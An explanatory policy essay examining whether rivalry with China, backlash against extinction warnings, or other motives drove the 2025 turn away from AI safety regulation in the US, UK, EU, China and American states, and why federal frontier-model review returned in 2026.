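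Most of Vance's case against regulation was economic and did not depend on competition with China. He said America's open rules had attracted investment, and that over half of the estimated $700 billion to be spent on AI worldwide in 2028 would probably go to the United States. He complained that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, left small firms with endless compliance costs, and that some firms blocked European users. He said foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept that".

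Vance's two most famous lines are about safety. Near the start, he said he had not come to discuss AI safety, "the title of the conference a couple of years ago", and added, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity." Later, in a passage on energy, he said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He had just scolded America's friends for deindustrializing and driving reliable power off their grids. He said the future would be won by building, from power plants to chip factories. The word "won" suggests a contest, but he did not say against whom.

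Just before the end, he also conceded that this did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters". He did not list the concerns he would keep, but elsewhere in the speech he accepted that predators use the internet to reach children and that hostile governments use AI for spying and war. He said nothing about biological weapons or AI escaping human control.

### The regimes he did not name

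The passages on authoritarian governments are the best evidence in the speech for the competition explanation. Vance said that "hostile foreign adversaries" had used AI to rewrite history, watch people and censor speech, and that some regimes had stolen it to strengthen their militaries. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft, and warned the audience that buying cheap, subsidised technology, "from CCTV to 5G equipment", meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

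Almost everyone in the hall must have understood that he meant China. The German broadcaster DW reported the warning alongside DeepSeek's effect on the markets. Vance's next remark, that if you aren't paying for the product then you are the product, also fits a free chatbot better than a surveillance camera. He may have left out the name for diplomatic reasons, so its absence is weak evidence of what he had in mind.

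Vance objected to regulation because it would stifle growth, favour incumbents and restrict speech. He objected to authoritarian regimes because they steal and spy, and he wanted tighter protection of American technology and wanted allies to stop buying from those regimes. He did not say in Paris that American safety rules would help authoritarian governments catch up, which is the central claim of the race argument.

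He came closest to joining the two in the vaguest part of the speech, a closing story about holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands and "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity" in the right ones. He added that if countries held themselves back on AI, they would alter the future of the project that Lafayette and the American founders had begun. On this view, the danger of AI depends on who has it, so an official who thinks this way has a strong reason to want to develop it first.

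Some commentators themselves linked the turn from AI safety to competition with China or to DeepSeek. CyberScoop's *In Paris, U.S. signals shift from AI safety to deregulation* (2025) said that competition with China would be a bigger priority, and summarised Vance's first point as American dominance "in the AI race". In R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a very favourable account, the link to the "DeepSeek moment" comes from the institute's own earlier analysis. These commentators may well have understood the administration correctly, but their interpretation is not a reason Vance gave.

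### Companies that ask for safety rules

Vance said the people "most aggressively demanding" regulation very often already had an advantage in the market. When a "massive incumbent" asked for safety rules, he said, leaders should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. This argument bears directly on the backlash explanation.

Vance made this charge in response to what AI companies had said. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had warned about their own technology, and Vance was suspicious when AI companies invited regulation.

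Vance had made the same charge seven months earlier as a senator from Ohio. At a U.S. Senate hearing on July 11, 2024 (*Senate Hearing 118-732*), he complained about "preemptive" overregulation and blamed the chief executives of large technology companies. He said they would "come and talk about the terrible safety dangers" of AI and urge Congress to regulate as quickly as possible. He feared that acting "under duress from the current incumbents" would help those companies rather than American consumers. Morgan Reed, who represented small app developers at the hearing, said some people had called for a federal agency to license large language models, and he expected the licences to go to companies worth trillions of dollars.

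Trump chose Vance as his running mate a few days later. VentureBeat's *Trump V.P. pick J.D. Vance praised for comments* (2024) collected reactions from people in technology who opposed new AI rules. Bindu Reddy, who runs an AI company that builds on open-source models, wrote "Vance NAILS IT!"

Half a year before R1, the future vice president was complaining about safety warnings and citing them as a reason to distrust regulation. This supports the backlash explanation. However, he objected to who gave the warnings and what they stood to gain, and did not say that the executives had exaggerated the danger. A more measured warning from the same executives, with the same request for rules, would have been open to the same suspicion.

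Vance had also distrusted these companies since before 2023. Roll Call reports that in 2021 he filed a brief supporting a lawsuit to have Google declared a public utility. He later called for the company to be broken up, and he supported Lina Khan, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, whom most Republicans criticised. The warnings seem to have added to a hostility he already felt.

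In Paris, Vance criticised massive incumbents, but he also defended "many of our most productive tech companies" against the Digital Services Act, which applies to Google. If distrust of incumbents had been his main motive, he would have had less reason to protect them from European regulators.

### What else predates DeepSeek

The argument about bias also predates the Paris speech. On June 3, 2024, Vance and two other Republican senators wrote to Google's chief executive about Gemini, the company's AI model. According to *Lummis, Lee and Vance Demand Answers from Google Over Woke Gemini AI* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2024), Gemini had responded to requests for historical pictures with black Vikings, a woman pope and a diverse set of Founding Fathers. In Paris, Vance told world leaders about image generators that had depicted George Washington as black and American soldiers of the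 First World War as women. He called this ridiculous, but it led him to promise that American AI would never restrict free speech.

Vance returned to the theme at a Bitcoin event in May 2025, where he repeated the idea that cryptocurrency is a right-leaning technology and AI "a left-leaning or a communist technology". He thought the idea was probably too simple but partly true (eWeek, *JD Vance at Bitcoin Event Weighs In On Whether AI Is Communist*).

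Vance could have made the race argument in 2024, since another Republican made it at the same hearing, but he spent his time on incumbents and on which states had written good privacy laws. Shortly after he finished, Senator Eric Schmitt of Missouri called China "our pacing threat" and asked whether strict rules could give an advantage to adversaries with more lenient ones. "Of course," Reed replied. Schmitt also accused the Biden administration of an "unholy alliance" with big technology companies, and feared that its work on AI was a way to silence political opponents. He combined arguments about China, incumbents and censorship without being prompted by DeepSeek.

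Vance had already complained about overregulation, incumbents and bias in the 2024 hearing and letter. In Paris he added points about European rules, energy, hostile regimes and American leadership. DeepSeek may have encouraged some of these additions, especially the warning about cheap technology, but the change of audience explains most of them at least as well. A Senate hearing on privacy had given him little reason to discuss power plants or alliances. In Paris he was speaking as vice president to foreign governments, some of which were considering rules for American companies.

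### A summit that had already dropped "safety"

Vance was right that the summit's title had changed. Britain called its 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park the AI Safety Summit, while France and India called theirs the AI Action Summit. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* promised "tangible action", a showcase of 50 public-interest projects and a "shift from science fiction to reality". Deseret News listed the five themes as public interest, work, global competition, ethics and international standards, with safety discussed as part of ethics.

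People who worked on AI risk were disappointed. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, recalls that they had expected some respect for the process begun at Bletchley. Krishnamurthy's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reported that the organisers had sidelined discussion of risks. President Emmanuel Macron had wanted an optimistic event about innovation and investment. Vance endorsed his emphasis on opportunity, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025).

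The summit's organisers had begun to look beyond safety before DeepSeek released R1 and before Trump's election. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Singh and Verdier write that the summit's working group on governance, which they chaired for India and France, met for seven months. It must have started around July 2024, when Biden was president.

The French example gives some support to both explanations. Macron announced €109 billion of investment and declared "We're in the race", which suggests that competition motivated him. But he wanted Europe to avoid relying too heavily on either the United States or China, so he was not thinking only of competition with Beijing. The phrase about science fiction, on the other hand, suggests impatience with the more dramatic warnings of 2023. Mark Scott of the Atlantic Council, quoted by CyberScoop, thought that fears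 of AI "eventually destroying humanity" had given way to the pursuit of economic gain.

In his closing address, after Vance had left, Macron agreed that Europe should cut red tape but defended regulation as a source of trust. Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* quotes Macron as saying, "We need these rules for artificial intelligence to progress."

### Two refusals to sign

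The summit ended with a Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. Its signatories agreed to make AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", to narrow digital divides and to protect human rights, gender equality and linguistic diversity. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counts 61 countries and regional blocs that signed, and China was among them. According to RUSI, the United States, the United Kingdom and several other participants in the Bletchley process refused to sign.

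Washington gave no official reason. Reuters reported that it did not immediately explain itself, and the Law Gazette that it declined to. Others offered these explanations:

- CSIS heard that the Americans disliked the focus on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity.
- A source close to the organisers told reporters that they had expected a refusal because the administration resisted strict regulation, according to the business news site PYMNTS.
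- Amit Elazari, a policy consultant who attended, told CyberScoop that the administration was still working out its own policy.
- Worldcrunch argued that the wording mattered less than the worldview behind it.

None of Vance's reasons involved China, even though China's signature gave the Americans an easy excuse not to sign. The statement was not binding, so signing it would not have hindered American developers, and refusing did not help them compete. The objection to inclusivity and diversity seems the most likely explanation for the refusal, because Trump had already attacked "engineered social agendas" in his January order. If so, the refusal had more to do with the civil-rights side of Biden's AI policy than with competition with China or the risk of human extinction.

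The British government said it "agreed with much of" the declaration but did not sign because the text offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and did not properly address "harder questions around national security", according to BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) reported that Downing Street also spoke of balancing "opportunity and security".

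So Britain wanted more attention to one kind of danger, while Vance wanted less talk of danger altogether. Some people doubted the official account. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. The obvious suspicion was that Britain wanted to please Trump. A Downing Street spokesman denied it, saying "This isn't about the US", according to The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK's stance on 'opportunity and security'* (2025).

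The government kept to this position. More than five months later, Twycross (2025), a minister, gave almost the same explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. The explanation fits Britain's decision after the Paris summit to replace "safety" with "security" in the name of its AI institute, though the government may also have repeated it because it was convenient. PYMNTS noted that an unnamed British source had told reporters that the Paris approach differed from that of the 2023 summit, and that Britain had been unable to change some of the wording. Britain hosted the 2023 summit, so its complaint may have been partly about losing its own agenda.

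### Cause or announcement?

In the speech, Vance mostly announced a position the administration already held. He cited Trump's "recent executive order" and said officials were preparing an action plan to avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime". The R Street Institute, which admired the speech, described it as the end of a one-month course correction that began when Trump revoked Biden's order.

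The AI Action Plan in July shared many themes with the speech, including deregulation, energy, workers, ideological bias and exports to allies. This overlap doesn't show that the speech influenced the Plan, since both could have come from the same group of advisers. There is no clear example of a measure that officials adopted or dropped because of the speech.

The best candidate for a policy change that Vance influenced is in Europe. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* reports that shortly after the summit the European Commission withdrew a proposed law that would have made it easier to sue companies for harm caused by AI. The withdrawal followed criticism from industry leaders and politicians, including Vance. But Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had already told the summit "we have to cut red tape and we will". (The headline above Adamson and Madhani's report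 makes her words seem to be Vance's.) The Commission was also under pressure from European companies, so at most Vance encouraged a decision it was already inclined to make.

Vance's stated reasons do not prove what motivated him. He had complained about incumbents and bias since 2024, so he clearly did not invent those arguments for Paris, and he may well have believed them. But his political friends also had an interest in light regulation. Third Way's *Who Has JD Vance's Ear on AI and Should We Be Concerned* traces his links to the investors Peter Thiel and David Sacks. Thiel introduced him to Sacks in 2021, and Sacks then donated to him and raised money for him. Thiel had also said that "crypto is libertarian; AI is communist", and Vance repeated much the same idea at the Bitcoin event. Vance could have taken his views from these men and still held them sincerely. He could also have been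 more worried about China than he said. Roughly a fifth of the speech concerned American leadership or hostile regimes, and he had nothing to gain from telling a room that included Chinese officials how close behind he thought their country was.

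## Did states, other governments and the public turn the same way?

On the day of Vance's speech in Paris, the European Commission announced that it expected to withdraw a proposed law on harm caused by AI. Three days later, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute. Britain and the EU had watched the same Chinese progress as Washington and moved in the same direction, at least in their language. Their reasons are harder to establish, because European leaders were also dealing with slow economies and a new American president.

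### Britain changed the institute's name

*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* mentions DeepSeek once, as an example of how suddenly innovation can arrive. Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and that the world had to avoid it "at all costs", although he also said that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", which sounds like a backlash against the warnings of 2023. He listed threats to human control among the subjects his scientists were studying, alongside chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. Howard Lutnick did not mention human control when he renamed the US AI Safety Institute that June.

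Kyle ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech, although Britain had pledged in 2023 that the institute would study bias and misinformation (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). Vance had attacked this kind of work in Paris, and according to Tech Brew, Politico found changes of wording on the institute's website that matched themes in his speech. So there is a decent case that American influence shaped this part of the decision. Competition with China would not explain it, since research on bias did not slow British developers.

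In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said that the AI Security Institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. But Kyle also added a team on criminal misuse and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. Ministers said this would help the economy because people who trust AI are more likely to use it. Britain had published its AI Opportunities Action Plan on January 13, 2025, a week before R1 came out and Trump took office, so neither event can explain the government's interest in growth. In 2026 the institute still described its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI.

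Britain had less to give up than this comparison suggests. Its institute had no power over companies, and Kyle told his audience that its tests were not "a barrier to market access". Kraus notes that the government also kept delaying its promised AI legislation. Because Britain had no binding rule on frontier models, it could keep its safety research while placing little burden on its developers.

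### The European Union delayed some rules and kept others

The Commission had proposed its AI liability law in 2022. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) explains that the law would have helped people who sued over harm from AI. Courts could have ordered a company to hand over technical documents. Once the claimant had proved the rest of the case, courts could also have presumed that the AI system caused the harm unless the company showed otherwise.

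The Commission adopted a work programme on February 11 that gave "no foreseeable agreement" among member states as the official reason for abandoning the proposal, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. Vance spoke that same day, so his speech is very unlikely to have caused the decision, although the administration's views were already known. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see EU's AI liability law dropped*, reported that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, had pushed hard for the withdrawal as part of a wider effort to simplify rules for business. The commissioner responsible for the proposal had put little effort into defending it. Verfassungsblog wrote that American opposition might have influenced the Commission, but that the proposal was already in trouble before the summit.

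Tech Brew reported that Virkkunen told the Financial Times she wanted to cut red tape and boost competition, and that she denied bowing to Vance. Her denial is weak evidence by itself because, as Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Policy Pivot* observed, the question of American coercion touches the EU's political autonomy, so she would have had to deny it in any case. *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (Meyer, 2025) reported in March that some of the legislators who had shaped the EU's AI Act feared the Commission would weaken it under pressure from Trump and lobbying by American companies.

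The larger retreat came later. On November 19, 2025, as the Council of the EU (2026) records, the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act through a "Digital Omnibus", which became law in July 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) set out the new timetable:

| Duties under the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
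|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including the largest | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Disclosing chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on sale |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products such as medical devices and toys | August 2027 | August 2028 |

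The EU postponed its rules on employers, banks and makers of medical devices, but kept its rules on the developers of the most powerful models. In August 2026, on schedule, the Commission gained the power to fine those developers. The Omnibus also gave the EU's AI Office the power to carry out inspections and impose recurring penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. Someone following the race argument would have done nearly the opposite and dropped the duties on frontier developers first.

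Legal 500 reports that the legislators justified the delay in the recitals, the part of an EU law that explains its purpose, by citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Virkkunen said when she proposed the delay that it was "not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, which also mentioned lobbying by American and European companies and concerns in Washington. The official reason is plausible, since companies cannot easily follow standards that don't exist yet, but it was also convenient for those who wanted a delay anyway.

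Economic worry probably mattered more than China or Trump. The AI delay was part of one of ten packages the Commission had proposed since February 2025 to simplify EU law, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The others covered subjects such as farming, chemicals and cars, which DeepSeek did not affect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also noticed the language of "simplification" and "protecting Europe's competitiveness". She thinks the AI Act regulates too much and dismissed the changes as "more cosmetic than real".

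### France in 2023

The best European evidence that competition can displace safety predates DeepSeek and Trump's return. In late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act. In a joint paper quoted by Kraus, the three governments asked for self-regulation so that European companies could have a voice "in the global race of AI". Eighteen months earlier, France had proposed extending the act to such models.

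Mistral, a French start-up, had raised €105 million in June 2023. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, a former digital minister and a founding member of President Emmanuel Macron's party, warned that the cost of compliance "could kill Mistral". France now had a company that might compete in this market, and its government changed its mind about regulation.

The timing counts against blaming either DeepSeek or Trump for the wider retreat. It fits the backlash explanation better, since the extinction statement appeared that same spring. But O and the three governments talked about cost and competitiveness, and Kraus doesn't report any complaint from them about exaggerated warnings. Mistral's main competitors at the time were American, so the French case is better evidence that governments relax rules when they have a company to promote than that rivalry with China makes them do so. France, Germany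 and Italy also lost the argument, because the final act regulated general-purpose models.

### The language of the G7

Kraus found that the word "safety" does not appear in the G7 leaders' June 2025 *Statement on AI for Prosperity*. The leaders' main concerns about AI in the statement were the strain on power grids and the risk of exclusion from a technological revolution. In 2023 the G7 had agreed on a voluntary code of conduct under which developers would test for biological threats and for models that might copy themselves. Its 2024 documents still discussed AI's risks alongside its opportunities.

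The absence of one word is a crude measure, but Kraus also compared the subjects the leaders covered, and the range had clearly narrowed. He describes the G7 as having come full circle, because its statements on AI between 2016 and 2018 were also mostly enthusiastic. On this view, the caution of 2023 and 2024 was an exception that began soon after the release of ChatGPT.

The statement isn't evidence that seven governments reached the same conclusion, because G7 leaders agree on a common text and one of them was Trump. Kraus ranks the Trump administration's influence as the main cause of the change, ahead of competition between countries, pressure from industry and AI's growing commercial success. He argues that leaders who were trying to calm disputes over tariffs and military aid had reason to avoid another one over AI. Kraus once worked for the Center for AI Policy, a group that campaigned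 for stronger regulation, and he regrets the change. But he uses the French case to show that Trump's influence doesn't fully explain it.

The allies had different motives. American pressure is the most likely explanation for the G7's silence on safety and for Britain's decision to stop studying bias. Worry about growth better explains the EU's delays. Fear of falling behind played a part in both cases, but Europeans feared falling behind the United States as well as China.

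The allies' choices also fit badly with the idea that the turn from AI safety was a backlash against extinction warnings. If those warnings had lost credibility, governments should have first dropped the risks most closely tied to them, such as loss of control. Instead, Britain dropped bias from its AI priorities but kept loss of control, and the EU postponed its rules on hiring software but kept those on the largest models.

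### China regulated its own companies

China was already regulating its AI companies when David Sacks claimed that it would not, but the strictness of its rules has varied over time. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels behind.

In 2022 and January 2023, when Chinese officials thought their country had largely caught up with America, they brought in binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. After seeing ChatGPT, they realized China had fallen behind. In April 2023 China's internet regulator drafted rules for generative AI that would have required all training data and output to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. Scholars and companies objected, and the final version in July was softer, though still burdensome. Officials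 also put off a comprehensive AI law. A Chinese scholar described the mood with a party phrase: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

China is the clearest case of what the competition explanation describes, a government relaxing its AI rules to catch up with a rival that had pulled ahead. But rivalry was not the only cause. China's economy grew by only 3.1% in 2022, youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and people had protested in the streets against the Covid lockdowns. Singer and Sheehan treat technological and economic weakness as joint causes, and until 2025 the two had always moved together.

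Sacks cited R1's release as a reason for lighter regulation in America, but in China it led to somewhat heavier regulation. With their confidence restored, Chinese officials adopted rules in March 2025 that required companies to label AI-generated content from September. Provincial authorities reportedly screened DeepSeek's potential investors, and some of its staff reportedly handed in their passports. Singer and Sheehan were not sure how far the tightening would go, since China's economy was still weak.

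Most of these rules protect the party's control of information. China has gone less far on the dangers that worried the signatories of 2023, and there its measures are mostly voluntary:

- Around the time of R1's release, sixteen companies made safety commitments that closely resembled those that companies from around the world had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.
- At the Paris summit, Chinese organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as the counterpart of other countries' safety institutes and credibly claims government support.
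- Xi Jinping warned senior party officials that AI could bring unprecedented risks.

The United States was therefore not the only country to restrain its developers, although China had different reasons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence. In Singer and Sheehan's account, China loosened its rules when it thought it was behind. That pattern is hard to apply to the United States, which loosened its rules while Sacks was estimating that it was three to six months ahead.

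### California and New York passed safety laws

American states felt the same rivalry without Trump's officials in charge. On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, another safety bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's revoked order. Those companies must:

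- publish a plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it;
- tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger;
- protect employees who report serious dangers.

Violations can cost up to $1 million each. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that an AI system carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control. Eight months after the DeepSeek shock, the state with the most AI companies to lose had recognized loss of control as a risk in law and imposed a reporting duty much like the one Trump had cancelled.

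New York followed in December, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act. It too makes large developers publish their safety procedures. The act also requires them to report incidents within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The legislature had passed a tougher version in June. Before signing, Hochul obtained amendments that brought it much closer to California's law and cut the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million.

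Both laws are milder than legislators first wanted. SB 53 omits SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down their models, as well as its provisions on liability for harm. Fear of driving away the industry probably weakened the laws, and a supporter of the competition explanation could cite this as evidence. But the governors were concerned about local companies before R1, and both still signed.

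States are an imperfect comparison because they don't conduct foreign policy. Nobody will blame a governor if China builds the best model, so governors can regulate at less political risk than a president. The federal turn also left a gap that states had a reason to fill. Their laws show that politicians who knew about DeepSeek could still vote for safety rules, but not what they would have done in the White House. Some state leaders also changed their minds. Kraus points to Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, who signed one of the country's major state AI laws in 2024 and a year later supported a federal moratorium on such laws.

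### Congress and the attempts to override the states

Members of Congress do share responsibility for national security, so their vote on that moratorium is more informative. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas championed a version that tied the ban to federal money for broadband, and argued that a patchwork of state rules would hold America back in its race with China. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

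Opposition to the ban was weaker than the margin suggests. A compromise between Cruz and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had collapsed the day before, and once it was clear that the ban would fail, even Cruz voted to remove it. Many opponents cared more about protecting children, musicians and the rights of states than about catastrophic risk. Seventeen Republican governors had asked Congress to drop the ban. The race argument was not enough to hold a Republican majority together against these other concerns, even though conditions that summer favored it. Republicans controlled both houses, the DeepSeek shock was five months old, and the White House was about to publish a plan called *Winning the Race*.

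Republican leaders tried again in the autumn, considering adding a similar ban to the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December. Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on December 11, 2025. In it, he described a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and said that American companies had to be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and he threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. He also asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress that would override state rules, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

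This order is stronger evidence for the competition explanation than the revocation of Biden's order, because Trump cited the AI race to justify a specific measure. He also repeated the older complaint about ideology, singling out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force AI systems to produce false answers. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Trump issued this one because Congress had refused to override state AI laws.

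### What Americans told pollsters

If fear of China had changed the public's priorities, support for safety rules should have fallen after January 2025. Two polls, one before that month and one after, asked Americans about a trade-off between speed and caution.

The AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger safety measures, commissioned a poll of roughly 1,000 Americans in late June 2024. TIME reported that respondents chose between "a careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach. The wording favoured that answer because it described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a respondent who feared China could have chosen it for that reason.

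Between April 25 and May 5, 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults a more neutral question: whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules, 9% chose speed, and the rest were unsure. The sponsor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, had no obvious interest in this result, since Eric Schmidt founded the group to strengthen America's position against China. But the question did not mention China, and it combined AI safety with data security, which is popular in its own right.

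The two polls were worded differently, so they can't show whether opinion moved by a few points. The best evidence on that is a repeated Pew Research Center question about whether people feel more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned was 52% in 2023, 51% in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025. The question doesn't cover regulation or China, but the answers would probably have shifted if the public mood had changed a lot.

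Few Americans choose a president for his AI policy, so officials could ignore an 80% majority with little political risk. A question about losing to China in a specific military technology might also have produced a different answer. But the polls show no public demand for fewer safety rules, which rules out the version of the competition explanation in which DeepSeek frightened voters and Trump's officials followed them in 2025.

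## Why did federal model review return in 2026 while the rivalry continued?

According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the White House in early May 2026 still regarded beating China at AI as an "existential priority" and was deeply sceptical of regulation. That same week, Google, Microsoft and xAI said they would give the government early access to their models so that CAISI, the former AI Safety Institute, could review them. A month later Trump signed an order on testing frontier models before release. Rivalry with China therefore seems not to have been enough on its own to displace safety in 2025, since it continued in 2026 while federal review returned.

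Voluntary federal testing had never completely stopped, but in 2026 the White House itself wanted to see the most capable models early and was willing to set up a process for it. The compulsory reporting that Trump had cancelled on his first day did not return.

### Why Mythos alarmed officials

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. Insurance Journal (2026) described it as a platform that could, in theory, find and exploit flaws in software faster than people can. Such a model can help a bank find and repair flaws in its systems, or help a thief break in through the same flaws. Anthropic gave access only to a small group of partners, including banks and large technology companies.

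Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street chief executives, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). On April 17, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reported that Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, planned to discuss the model with Dario Amodei. By early May, Platformer reported, the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from about 50 companies to 120. It cited security, but it also worried that Anthropic would not have enough computing power left for its government customers. Anthropic denied that it would run short.

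Officials could check this danger for themselves by running the model on real software. Nobody could do that with the extinction statement of 2023.

There is little sign that Mythos changed David Sacks's mind, at least, although Platformer presents the response to the model as a change of mind by people who had sneered at AI safety. Sacks had recently left his post as Trump's AI adviser for a seat on a council of science advisers, and he later opposed the order. The officials who took Mythos most seriously, above all Bessent, were mostly not the ones known for mocking the warnings. The model may therefore have changed whom the president listened to on AI more than it changed the sceptics' views.

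Rivalry may even have added to the alarm. Platformer assumed officials were thinking about foreign governments, which would soon have similar technology to use against American infrastructure. If the American lead was still only a few months, about what Sacks had estimated after R1, the government had only that long to repair the flaws Mythos could find before a Chinese model could find them too. On that reasoning, early government access helps the United States compete.

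### The cancelled signing of May 21

Trump was due to sign an order at a White House ceremony on the afternoon of Thursday, May 21. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from the MAGA movement had urged him to make testing of advanced models compulsory, according to the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*. The order was much less demanding. The day before the ceremony, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the Oval Office to watch him sign it.

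Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reported that Trump spoke to Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. One official said that Sacks had called "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it". The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

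Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, and he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) quotes him at greater length, praising AI for bringing in jobs and saying the order "could have been a blocker". Some of Nextgov's sources said the signing was postponed because several of the chief executives could not come.

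A source told Axios the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". The source added that Sacks "also hated it" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted".

Sacks reportedly relayed industry fears that voluntary review would become a licensing system, slow American developers and give China the lead. Axios did not report what Musk or Zuckerberg told Trump, and their companies did not respond to its questions. xAI had agreed to early government access about two weeks earlier, so Musk did not necessarily oppose all testing.

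Trump's remark is better evidence for the competition explanation than most of what officials said in 2025. He cited China on the day of the decision, about a specific measure, and he gave up a ceremony that his staff had already arranged. But the unnamed source may also be right, because a president who hates regulation is easily persuaded that a particular rule helps China. The word "doomers" gives the backlash explanation some support, because it suggests that somebody close to the decision held the order's association with AI pessimists against it. The word came from one anonymous person, though, not from Trump.

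### What changed in twelve days

On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 without a ceremony. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called it "nearly identical" to the version Trump had refused in May. The table compares the leaked draft, as described by Axios and by Frazier and Rozenshtein, with the signed text in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

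| Provision | May draft, as reported | Order of June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Compulsory licensing | Not authorised | Not authorised |
| Government access | Up to 90 days before release | Up to 30 days before release to "trusted partners" |
| Models covered | NSA leads classified tests that set the threshold | NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials |
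| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Led by the Treasury | Led by the Treasury, in consultation with cybersecurity agencies |

The clearest change is the cut from 90 days to 30, but the two periods may not cover the same stages. O'Brien described the 30 days as a wait before public release. In the signed text, they come before a developer shares its model with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who may then have it for some time before the public does. If the draft's 90 days covered both stages, Trump shortened the process by less than 60 days.

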